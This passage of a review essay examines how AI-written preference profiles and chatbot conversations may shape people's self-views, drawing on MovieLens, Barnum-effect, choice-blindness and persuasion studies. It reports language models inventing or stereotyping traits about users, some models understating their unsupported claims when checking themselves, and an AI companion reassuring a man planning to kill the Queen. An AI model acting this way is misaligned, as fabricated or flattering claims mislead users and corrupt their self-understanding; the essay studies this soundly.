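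To fill the two long-term boxes, the software collected the tags that other users had attached to the films in the top and bottom quarters of each user's ratings. It sorted the tags into up to five groups, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote a sentence about each group. The software dropped any group of dislikes that closely resembled a group of likes. For the recent box, the model wrote five sentences based on the genres, actors, directors, years and languages of films the user had rated highly in the past year. The researchers checked the summaries of 100 users and judged 98% faithful to the groups of tags. This check does not show whether the tags described the users accurately.

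After someone had rated enough new films, the software wrote a new version of their profile, using any edits they had made. The site's recommender ignored the profiles, so they had almost no effect on which films it recommended. Few other studies of real profiles have limited this effect so much. A profile could still have affected recommendations indirectly, because someone who reread it and then changed some old ratings would presumably have received different ones.

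#### What people changed

Only 216 people, about 12%, edited their summaries, making 1.89 edits each on average. They kept nearly two thirds of the sentences about long-term likes, but removed or completely rewrote more than half of those about dislikes. One person replaced a sentence about disliking films with strong female characters with "Reality TV is garbage". Another, whose summary described a dislike of films starring Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton or Michael Moore, deleted the first two names.

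The dislikes were probably worse because a tag records what is in a film, not why someone rated it low. A person who disliked one dull film with strong female characters may have objected only to the dullness.

Sun and colleagues argue that such mistakes can be useful, because a plausible but wrong description prompts people to say what they really think. In the reality TV edit, for example, the user stated a clear opinion that the system hadn't guessed. But a mistake can help this way only if the user objects to it, and 88% of the users changed nothing.

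Editing peaked in the second week and then declined. Sun and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the summaries and people's own views were converging. People may also have lost interest once the page was no longer new, or decided that further corrections weren't worth the effort. Even if views did converge, the summaries may have come closer to people's views, as intended, or people may have shifted their views towards the summaries, which would be uptake. A count of edits can't distinguish between these possibilities.

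#### What happened to their viewing

Sun and colleagues had no control group because they wanted to offer the page to everyone who qualified. They compared 1,559 people who made no edits, 120 who made one, and 96 who made two or more. They describe the first group as people who read and reflected on their summaries, but report no data on whether these people opened the page. The study therefore compares editors with everyone else and provides little evidence about the effect of reading.

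One-time editors looked at 226% more films than non-editors and rated 63% more. Both groups of editors also logged in more often and changed more of their old ratings. Nearly all of these differences were too small to count even as small effects by the researchers' standard, which requires an effect to account for at least 1% of the variation between people. Only the difference in films viewed met that standard, at 2.1%.

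The editors had also chosen to edit, and in the eight weeks before the trial they already differed from non-editors in how often they rated films, logged in and revised old ratings. Sun and colleagues adjusted for this earlier behaviour, but the adjustment can't account for new enthusiasm for films. Someone who developed it that April would have had more reason both to look up films and to edit a page about their tastes.

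The findings on variety are the most relevant to whether profiles change preferences, but the paper contradicts itself about them. The results section reports that people who edited once viewed a less varied set of films than non-editors, while variety was unchanged for those who edited more than once. But the discussion says that editors viewed more varied films, and presents this as a benefit. The results section is more reliable because it gives the figures.

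Less varied viewing could mean that people adopted the profile's description of their tastes, or that they found better words for tastes they already had, and it's impossible to tell which from a viewing log. The effect explained only 0.3% of the variation, and one-time editors already differed from non-editors in how varied their viewing was before the trial. MovieLens also doesn't stream films, so "viewing" one presumably means opening its page.

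#### What people thought of it

Sun and colleagues invited all 216 editors to a survey, and 26 completed it. On average, respondents said the page did little to help them understand their preferences. Some complained that it drew very specific conclusions from a few ratings, and one had been rating films they watched with other people. Another called the model "a global averaging calculator".

This result does not support the view, but the trial may have been an unfair test of it. Everyone in the trial had rated more than 20 films and logged in more than 12 times the year before, so most of them probably knew their tastes quite well. One respondent suggested that the page would be more useful to newcomers, as Bem's self-perception theory would also predict.

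### Discovery or borrowed wording

The trial's most direct evidence of better self-knowledge comes from four people who described their taste in films in October 2024 and again after the trial.

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | Goes through phases of watching one genre after another | Chooses by mood, such as well-acted comedy or suspense, or explores one foreign director's films |
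| Second | Would like a graph that puts the ratings in context | Loves good horror, hybrid genres and films that are well written or well shot |
| Third | Lists seven genres, from young adult to science fiction | Names supernatural romance, fantasy and films that demand attention to clues and twists |
| Fourth | Gives a broad, reflective account | Recently hated *Ichi the Killer* but "historically loved" *World of Kanako* |

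Sun and colleagues conclude that the profile may help people express their preferences more clearly, though they note that the fourth person became less reflective. The first and third people's descriptions became more specific. The second person's earlier answer was a feature request, so it can't show how their self-description changed.

Several ordinary factors could explain the improvement. Seven months had passed, and these people had already answered the question once. They were also among the few who had both edited their summaries and completed the later survey. Nobody compared them with people who had written two descriptions without seeing a profile.

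They may also have borrowed from the profile. The later survey asked people to describe themselves just after they had rated the three boxes, which covered recent likes, long-term interests and dislikes. The fourth person's answer has the same structure, naming something recent, something long-standing, something loved and something hated. That could be a coincidence, but it shows how a profile might influence the way people describe themselves even when every fact is their own. Sun and colleagues didn't compare the four descriptions with the summaries those people had read, which would have been a simple check for borrowed wording.

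People don't always notice when they have borrowed from an AI's writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write personal texts such as wedding vows, some from scratch and some by editing an AI draft until it sounded like them. As measured by software, editing brought the drafts closer to each person's own style, but the edited texts still resembled AI writing, and other people's edited drafts, more than they resembled that person's unaided writing. Yet participants felt that the edited texts represented their style as well as their unaided ones did. The study measured style, and nobody in it edited a description of themselves, but it suggests that someone can rework an AI-written profile and mistakenly feel that it is now in their own words.

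*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) addressed self-discovery more directly. Twenty people, all in their twenties, exchanged messages with an AI companion for about a month. An AI system then inferred their values from the conversations by predicting each person's answers to a standard questionnaire, which participants had also answered themselves. When they compared the two charts without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and five preferred the AI's.

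Some of those who preferred the AI's chart had good reasons. One had misread several questions, and another thought that Korean respondents like herself tended to choose answers in the middle. The AI had described these people better than they had described themselves, which is what supporters of visible profiles hope for.

Two other cases show how hard it is to tell help from persuasion. One participant had rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, and the AI had rated it 2. She thought this was fair, because she cared about nature but did little for it. Another had rated living in a secure and stable country 5, and the AI had rated it 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. He read the AI's explanation and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues regard his reaction as automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

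Both people had rated a value highly, then read a much lower score with a fluent explanation and accepted the lower score. The first could check the AI's conclusion against what she knew about her own behaviour, and doing so helped her distinguish caring about something from acting on it. The second knew only that he hadn't mentioned the subject, which is poor evidence that he didn't value it. Neither answered the questionnaire again, so it is unknown whether any change in their values, or even in their reports of them, lasted beyond the interview.

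### Learning about oneself from others

People often learn about themselves from other people, so a profile's help isn't suspect just because it comes from outside. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, points out that people usually work out the story of their lives as they tell it, and that listeners affect the story by asking questions, offering interpretations and disagreeing. For example, Osler's sister would agree that Osler is a bossy older sister, but would question the idea that she is a quiet one.

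A new description can also change the thing it describes and still be a correction. Carrigan (2024), in *Seeing my response under the new description allows me to experience it*, quotes an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Someone is angry about what another person did and takes the anger for moral indignation. They then realise they were actually angry because the other person's action made their own inaction look bad, and the anger feels different. Most people would say this person had come to understand themselves better, even though the realisation changed their feelings.

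Taylor's example is a serious challenge to the view that every change caused by a profile is a distortion. It also suggests how to recognise a correction. The new description is a correction because the embarrassment was there before anyone named it, and the embarrassment explains things that indignation did not. Similarly, if Marta realises that she likes dry humour, she should be able to remember solemn films that bored her. This test isn't foolproof, because people can find memories to support a mistaken description, as some did when they saw the interests that advertisers had assigned to them.

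Osler is more worried about AI as a partner in this process. She shares the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's concern that a neat answer can give people a pleasant feeling of having understood something, so they stop thinking about it. Spotify, for example, has given listeners a "listening personality", such as The Connoisseur or The Time Traveller. A listener who is pleased with the label may not ask what it leaves out, and so may not do the reflecting that Sun and colleagues hoped a profile would prompt.

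Some readers notice when a description is neat but empty. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) discusses a blogger who asked ChatGPT to describe him and received a flattering portrait of an eloquent, curious person. He thought it "sounded like me without being about me". The risk of being misled is greater when the details are right and only the story connecting them is wrong. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people use computers, gives the example of an AI-assisted application essay that links an applicant's real experiences into a career story they don't recognise.

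Osler also worries about narrative deference, the philosopher Eleanor Byrne's term for letting someone else have authority over an important part of one's story. People may defer to a chatbot because it talks to them like a friend but, being a machine, seems impartial. The man who decided that he didn't value his country's stability may have been deferring in this way. Osler supports her concerns with arguments and individual cases, which show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

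Her last concern is that AI may give people too much control over their own story, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Her example is an extreme one, a man arrested in 2021 over a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his AI companion had reassured him about his abilities. He was later diagnosed with psychosis, and his case is very different from that of someone reading a profile that lists their favourite films.

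Editable profiles could still produce a mild version of the same problem. On MovieLens, the software used people's edits when it wrote the next summary. If Marta wishes she loved silent films and adds that she does, she may read a few weeks later that she loves them, in a summary supposedly based on her ratings. Radlinski and colleagues count the chance to state aspirations as a benefit, and suggest keeping preferences users have confirmed separate from those the system has inferred. But this wouldn't separate Marta's aspiration from her actual tastes, because the confirmed list would include both.

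## Whether people notice when the description is wrong

An edit button improves a profile only if people notice the mistakes in it. If they usually do, a false line about Marta will last only until she next opens the page, and users will correct most of the mistakes in profiles they can see. If people often miss mistakes, they will accept some of them as facts about themselves and could develop tastes that the AI made up. Most MovieLens users left their summaries unedited, which is consistent with either possibility.

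### Descriptions that fit everyone

The classic evidence that people accept descriptions too easily comes from a psychology class, reported in Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer had 39 students fill in a questionnaire about topics such as hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the thirteen statements from a newsstand astrology book. The students rated how well the sketch captured their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it a 5 and 18 gave it a 4, and the class average was 4.26. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. Psychologists call this tendency to accept generic descriptions as personal the Barnum effect, or the Forer effect.

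Forer argued that such statements are true of nearly everyone, but that people who recognise a trait in themselves can't easily see how common it is in others. For example, all but one of the students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. A University of Nantes teaching page adds that the description should contain more praise than criticism and come from someone people trust, and that the effect is greater when people believe the description is unique to them. Many readers of a visible profile will already believe this, because the service wrote the profile from their own data.

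One of Forer's statements could come from a preference profile. Students read that they preferred "a certain amount of change and variety" and disliked being restricted, and 37 of the 39 agreed. If a music service told its listeners that they like to mix old favourites with new discoveries, nearly all of them would probably agree too.

Most of the statements probably were true of the students, so they weren't overlooking errors. Their mistake was to conclude that the questionnaire had revealed something particular about them. One student accepted only 5 of the 13 statements and rated the sketch 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Readers of a profile could make a similar mistake. A line about variety that fits everyone might impress Marta and make her less critical of the next line, which says she dislikes comedies. Forer didn't test whether trust carries over in this way, but he concluded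 that people judge a whole sketch less reliably than its separate statements. A service would therefore learn more by asking Marta about each line than by asking whether the profile sounds like her.

The effect is easy to reproduce. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, Gonthier and Thomassin (2024) gave a short, fake online test to 2,269 psychology undergraduates who had not yet taken a course on psychological measurement. Of the students, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists.

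Both studies measured whether people accepted their descriptions, and neither shows that the descriptions changed anyone. A student who agrees that they are self-critical may have thought so for years before reading the sketch. Vague descriptions also give people little to act on, since someone who reads that they like a certain amount of variety can carry on as before.

### Choices that people never made

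A false line such as "doesn't like lentils" is more specific than anything in Forer's sketch. The closest experiments study choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that a choice attributed to them is not the one they made.

The original study, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

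Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including every swap they mentioned in a later interview raised the total to no more than 26%. They caught more when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike. Most explained the choice they hadn't made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, so they can't have been remembering their original reasons.

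The same researchers later tried this with food and drink. The Psychologist reports that participants often failed to notice a swap between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or between teas that smelled of mango and of Pernod. Giving them an added reason to care made no difference. Someone who knows whether they like grapefruit may still lose track of which jam they just chose.

Missing a swap can also affect what people choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people did the face task and then chose between the same pairs again, with no swaps. They picked the same face as before in 93.3% of ordinary pairs but only 56.6% of swapped ones. At the end, they rated every face separately on a ten-point scale. In ordinary pairs, the face they had first chosen scored 1.2 points more than the one they had rejected, compared with 0.2 points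 more in swapped pairs.

Participants returned to their original choice 43.8% of the time when they had missed the swap, compared with 82.5% when they had noticed it. This difference may exaggerate how much noticing protects people, because they are probably more likely to miss a swap when they had little preference between the two faces. The comparison between ordinary pairs and all swapped pairs, noticed or not, avoids this problem because the researchers decided which pairs to swap.

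Participants' preferences may have changed partly because they held the photo of the rejected face, looked at it again and thought of reasons to like it, and not only because they were told "you chose this one". Doing these things could make a face more attractive regardless of who picked it. Someone who reads a line in a profile does none of them unless they stop to think about why the line might be true.

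The card trick is also more convincing than a profile. Participants saw themselves point at a photograph and were then apparently handed the same one, so to doubt the result they had to doubt their own eyes or the experimenter. Marta knows that her profile is a computer's guess. But she may find errors harder to notice, because she can't remember every film she has watched in the past year, while participants in the face study only had to remember a choice they had made seconds earlier.

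### Reversed political opinions

Political opinions should be harder to shift than preferences between strangers' faces, which are weak and which people have little reason to defend. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that tested this in Sweden, with 140 and 232 people.

Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with twelve statements about schools, health care and the environment on a scale from 0 to 100. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so someone who favoured free homework help for all pupils might now appear to oppose it. Half the participants only read out the answers on the screen, and the other half also explained them. Participants could change any of these answers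 by pressing a button next to it.

Participants corrected 48% of the reversed answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 people each saw three reversed answers and together corrected just over half of them.

Participants rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. The table shows the share of these later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer.

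| Experiment and time | Reversed answer accepted | Reversed answer corrected | Answer left alone by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, minutes later | 73% | 10% | 11% |
| First, a week later | 41% | 10% | 12% |
| Second, minutes later | 67% | 6% | 13% |
| Second, a week later | 47% | 8% | 17% |

In more than two fifths of the cases where people accepted a false record of their own opinion, they therefore changed sides after seeing it once and were still on the new side a week later. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because people accepted reversals more often when their opinions were weak, and a weak opinion needs to move only a little to cross the midpoint. Across all reversed answers, including those that people corrected, the average shift compared with untouched answers was 12 to 13 points after a few minutes and about 5 to 7 points after a week.

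Participants who had to explain their answers corrected somewhat more of the reversals (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second), although the difference was not statistically significant. But when they accepted a reversal, they shifted further than people who had only read it out. After a week, the shift was about 20 points for those who had given reasons and 10 for the rest. Across all the reversed answers, asking for reasons made no clear difference. If a service wrongly says that Marta likes quiet films, asking her why may therefore help her notice the mistake or lead her to convince herself that she likes them.

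Correcting a reversed answer did not always fully undo its influence. In the second experiment, people who spent longer explaining and correcting a reversed answer moved slightly further towards it. Strandberg and colleagues had the impression that these participants often began to argue for the false position before they rejected it.

Participants showed surprisingly little resistance to reading the opposite of what they thought. In an article for Scientific American, the researchers suggest that people defend their opinions against criticism from others but have no reason to defend themselves against an opinion they believe is their own, which would explain the absence of reactance here. A profile falls between these two cases, because a company wrote it but presents it as a record of what the reader did. Marta may resist "You prefer quiet, serious films" as someone else's judgment but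 accept "You watched mostly quiet, serious films this year", even if both are wrong.

### Swapped answers from an AI

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) applied the method to a task like the one AI companies pay raters to do to help train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each compared twenty pairs of chatbot answers and selected the better answer in each pair. Immediately after four of these choices, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked why.

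Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus and, after the swap, saw the other answer, which wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised that answer as "specific and accurate".

Several features of the study lowered the detection rate. The texts were unfamiliar, the page showed only one of the two answers, and a swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that this was not their choice. Participants may also not have had strong preferences. Their choices matched the preferences already recorded for the same pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wu didn't measure later preferences, so the study can't show whether the swaps changed what anyone liked.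 It does suggest that when people rate things they care little about, they won't notice if the system records the opposite.

Strandberg and colleagues' participants noticed about half of their reversed political answers, over five times the rate in Wu's study. They had opinions about schools and the environment before the experiment, so they could compare the answers on the screen with those opinions.

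### People who notice and stay silent

Most of these studies count a swap as missed if the participant doesn't object. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. They ran two experiments on a computer, with eight swaps per person, and measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. After revealing the trick, they showed participants all the pairs and asked which ones had involved a swap.

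In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time, and later identified 83% of those they hadn't reported. They rarely picked out a pair without a swap, so they weren't just guessing. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't reported. Some of those who had stayed silent thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made an error, and others assumed the false outcomes were part of the experiment.

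The second experiment used faces, like the original study, and the result was weaker. The 23 participants reported 60% of the swaps but later identified only 29% of the rest. Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the swaps they didn't report.

That estimate may be too high. Once people know about the trick, they can look at a pair, remember which picture they liked and which one they had to explain, and infer a swap. They may also not want to think they were fooled. In the experiment with faces, 11 of 20 participants mentioned the swaps before the researchers revealed them, but all 22 who were asked afterwards and answered said they had noticed. Forer found something similar in 1949. Three weeks after the students learned of the trick, he asked 32 of them to recall their ratings of the sketch, and 8 of the 16 who had given it a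 5 remembered a lower number.

In the first experiment, only 10 of the 41 participants reported the first swap, and reports became more common with later swaps. Someone reading a profile with one false line is more like a participant on the first swap than on the eighth.

Still, the objection is serious for the studies of faces and AI answers, which did not invite participants to report mistakes. It applies less to the political experiments, which had a button for changing answers and an experimenter who pointed it out to anyone who hesitated. People who notice a mistake and say nothing may also still change their preferences. Some of Grassi and colleagues' participants seem to have seen the other picture, decided it was just as good and changed their minds.

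When someone leaves a mistake in their profile uncorrected, its effect depends on whether they noticed it. If Marta notices a wrong line but doesn't bother to fix it, it won't change how she sees herself, but the service will keep recommending films based on it. Any change in her tastes would then come from exposure to those films. If she doesn't notice, the mistake can influence her both through the recommendations and by changing how she sees herself.

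### What language models invent about people

Companies don't set out to plant false claims as the experimenters did, but language models often make claims about people without evidence. *The Personalization Mirage* (August 2026) measured how often. Sun, Zhang and Sheng gave twelve models three facts about each of 150 invented people, usually an occupation and a hobby or two. The models then did six tasks for each person, such as writing a dating profile or describing the person's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four groups.

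| Type of claim | Meaning | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the person said | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | About 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Relies on assumptions about a job or social group | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the three facts | 31.1% |

The last two groups together made up 35% to 49% of each model's claims. The sorting seems reliable, since a human annotator who checked 400 of the claims agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

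These figures are not error rates for the profiles people see in their apps, because a claim with no evidence behind it can still be true. Three facts are also far fewer than a chat assistant has about a regular user, and some of the tasks almost required invention. In the most imaginative tasks, such as describing an apartment, 59% of claims were unsupported, compared with 27% in more concrete ones, such as choosing a gift. Real profiles are probably more accurate. Monteiro and colleagues' participants rated most of the inferences from their own chats as accurate, though the research on choice blindness is a reason to be cautious about such ratings. Invented claims are most relevant to new users, whose profiles are based on very little information.

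A claim that a model makes up may stay in the profile. In a small follow-up test, twelve models updated a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. Nine added inferred attributes at a roughly steady rate, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier ones. But the test covered only two invented people, and the models had instructions to preserve what they had stored.

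When Sun, Zhang and Sheng had the models check their own claims, each was moderately good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, but some greatly underestimated how many were unsupported. Qwen3-8B, the smallest of Alibaba's models in the test, classed 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the outside judge classed 49% that way. A company that relied on such a check would leave many of the mistakes for readers to find.

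### Which mistakes readers are likely to catch

The clearest finding is that people catch mistakes more often when they already have a firm view on the matter. In Strandberg and colleagues' two experiments, people's average confidence in their original answers was 70 and 77 out of 100 for the reversed answers they corrected, and 56 and 58 for those they accepted. Familiarity seems to help too. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between chocolate brands they knew, and another in which people caught nearly all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. General interest in a subject may not be enough, though. People who said they were more engaged in politics were no better at spotting reversed political answers. Similarly, someone who loves films might still miss a mistake about their taste in a genre they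 have never thought about.

There is less evidence that people catch unwelcome claims more readily than flattering ones. MovieLens users rejected more of the sentences about their dislikes, but those sentences were probably also less accurate. Only 12 of Forer's 39 students accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, but 38 accepted that they sometimes had serious doubts about their decisions, which is also unflattering. People will apparently accept mild criticism if it is true of almost everyone.

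Specific claims ought to be easier to check than vague ones, but only for readers who have something to compare them with. People missed many swaps of face photographs and of positions on free homework help, even though both are specific.

In an example from Sun, Zhang and Sheng, a software engineer mentions that they went rock climbing last weekend and that their cat knocked over their coffee. A model might conclude that the engineer is probably single, lives in a modern minimalist apartment, enjoys indie rock and prefers nature trips to city tours. The engineer knows whether they are single and what their apartment looks like, and probably knows whether they like indie rock. The claim about trips is harder to judge. It is harmless, and the climbing makes it plausible, as a label must be for people to accept it. If the engineer has never compared the two kinds of trip, they also have no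 existing preference to check the claim against, and they are likely to leave it in the profile when they delete the others.

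## Whether the change lasts and reaches real choices

Suppose the software engineer leaves the claim about nature trips in the profile and, ten minutes later, rates a week in the mountains one point higher than they otherwise would have. This matters little if the effect is gone by the time they book a holiday. Most of the experiments described so far measured people within minutes, often with a questionnaire. There are partial exceptions. False records of political opinions still had some influence a week later, and people who saw ads for a green product gave real money soon afterwards. But no experiment seems to have compared the choices that readers and non-readers of an AI-written profile made weeks later.

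Two experiments from 2026 show what conversations with a chat assistant may change in people who haven't read a profile. A study of profiles would have to subtract such changes to isolate the profile's effect. One of the experiments also shows how quickly such a change can disappear.

### Value priorities before and after a chat

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 adults in the United States write advice on three dilemmas, one after another. The dilemmas came from Reddit posts, and in each, the poster's interests conflicted with other people's. One poster, for example, was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay with a partner in the city they preferred.

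After each piece of advice, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled the people in 19 short portraits. Their score for personal focus was the average rating of seven portraits about independence, pleasure, achievement and power, minus the average of ten about security, tradition and concern for others.

The first and third dilemmas involved no AI. Before advising on the second, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (fifty per model). The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other fifty participants read a fixed AI-written text about the same considerations.

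Personal focus rose 0.43 points more among people who used ChatGPT than among these readers, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the rise came from the portraits about achievement and power, while concern for others hardly fell. After the third dilemma, the differences from the readers ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

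The third phase took only about six minutes, so the shift disappeared almost as soon as people turned to something else. However, about a third of the narrowing happened because the readers' personal focus kept rising, not because the other groups' scores fell. Participants also changed dilemmas when they stopped using the AI, so the shift may have faded, or it may have persisted only for the dilemma they had discussed. If it persisted, a profile's influence on Marta could likewise return whenever she opens the film app.

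The study also can't show whether the shift affected anyone's decisions. Participants' advice reused words and ideas from their own chats. But Rahman and colleagues didn't score what the advice recommended, so it is unknown whether people whose personal focus rose were more likely to tell the writer to take the job.

### Self-descriptions that moved towards the chatbot's

A conversation can also change how people describe themselves. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, a 2026 paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Li, Song and colleagues had 92 American adults chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the other half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

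Before and after the chat, participants rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%. The researchers also had GPT-4o complete the same scale 100 times and used its average ratings as a measure of its personality. They then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and added up the gaps between each person's ratings and GPT-4o's averages.

| Topics | Total gap before | Total gap after | Average change per trait |
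|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 4.19 | 3.83 | 1.8 percentage points closer |
| Impersonal | 4.55 | 4.38 | 0.8 percentage points closer |

The personal group showed a small but statistically significant change (0.22 standard deviations), while the impersonal group showed no statistically significant change. Of the 46 people in the personal group, 33 said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves. Only 13 of the 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of the traits, so the chatbot wasn't simply telling people what they were like.

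The impersonal group still moved almost half as far as the personal group, so part of the change may come from answering the same questions twice. Mood is another possible explanation. Twelve of the 20 traits were positive, and people who had enjoyed a chat about themselves may have rated themselves more favourably. If the chatbot's ratings were favourable too, this would look like movement towards its personality. A second chatbot with different traits would have helped separate these explanations, but everyone talked to the same one.

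People's preferences tended to move more in longer conversations (a correlation of 0.25), but conversation length accounts for only about 6% of the differences in movement between people. Participants could also choose when to stop after the first five minutes and ten turns. Those who were getting on well with the chatbot may have both talked longer and moved further, so the correlation doesn't show that longer exposure causes more change. Li and colleagues describe the changes as short-term and did not follow up with participants later.

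Both experiments make profiles in chat assistants harder to study. Someone who uses an assistant for a month and then reads its summary of them may see themselves differently because of the chats rather than the summary. A fair test needs a comparison group that has the same kind of chats but never sees the summary.

### How quickly other effects fade

Several experiments have followed people for longer after a conversation with a chatbot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for positions on British policy, then surveyed people again 5 to 10 months later. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) had Democrats spend five minutes discussing Republicans' views on the environment with a chatbot. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about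 fifty people took part in a test of a chatbot designed to shift moral judgements. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested a dialogue meant to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong.

The table shows the effects compared with a control conversation. Each row uses its own scale, so the numbers can only be compared within a row.

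| Study | Measure | Effect at first | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a policy | 12.9 | 1.9 after a median of ten months |
| *Synthetic Contact* | Warmth towards Republicans | 0.39 | 0.08 after one week |
| *Brief chatbot interactions* | Moral judgements | 0.11 | 0.13 after two weeks |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Self-rated humility | 0.19 | 0.19 after two weeks |

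The two lasting effects suggest that the influence of a short conversation doesn't always wear off, but neither is firmly established. The effect on moral judgements after two weeks only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). The humility study relied on self-ratings, so people may have remembered which answers the dialogue encouraged.

Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv, in which a 30-minute exercise to strengthen concern for others still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

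All three interventions were deliberate attempts to change people, and at least the humility dialogue had them reflect at some length. Reflection may help a change last. When people accepted a false record of their political opinions, those who had also explained the opinion kept more of the resulting shift a week later. The effect of a line that Marta glances at should therefore fade sooner than the effect of one she has defended to a friend.

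### From opinions to actions

Even a lasting change of opinion may not affect what people do, and people may act differently without changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both opinions and actions among 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions, which meant entering their name and email address on another website. Compared with a neutral chat, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

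But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, though both figures are imprecise with so few versions. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures increased mainly among people who already had. A profile might similarly prompt Marta to watch more of the quiet films she already likes without making her like them any more, and a questionnaire about her tastes wouldn't detect that effect.

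One of the eight versions in the second experiment worked rather like a label by encouraging participants to see themselves as people who turn their values into action. This raised signing, but by less than helping them plan when and how they would sign, which raised it by 21.2 points. The result suggests that describing people to themselves can lead to a real action, at least in a conversation aimed at that action.

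A change that shows up in someone's actions straight after a conversation may not last. In the last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a persuasive AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had a neutral chat. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the AI no longer had a detectable effect.

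### What could make a profile's effect last longer

Unlike a conversation, which ends, a profile stays in the app. Its reader can reread it and show it to friends, and the system keeps using it. Each of these could make the profile's effect last longer, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

No study seems to have tested what happens when people reread the same description of themselves. The decline in editing on MovieLens may mean that few people reread theirs, though feed labels such as Instagram's "From Running" could keep reminding them of the description.

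There is better evidence that repeated use of an assistant can change a preference. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal conversations, the share who preferred AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those assigned impersonal conversations, it went from 20.2% to 19.0%. But the first group was having personal conversations with an AI, not reading a description that said they liked them. The last measurement was on day 28, so it is unknown whether the preference outlasted the daily chats.

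Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tried to separate the effects of repeated use and personalisation. For five days, 992 people discussed their relationships with a language model. For one group, the model had an AI-written description of the person, based on a questionnaire. For a second, it had summaries of their earlier conversations, and for a third it had no personal information. People felt closer to the model and found it more useful after each session, at about the same rate in all three groups. Participants didn't see the descriptions, which were in the model's instructions, so this result concerns the exposure route. It suggests that a new user's attitude to an assistant may change a good deal in the first week, whether or not the assistant has a description of them.

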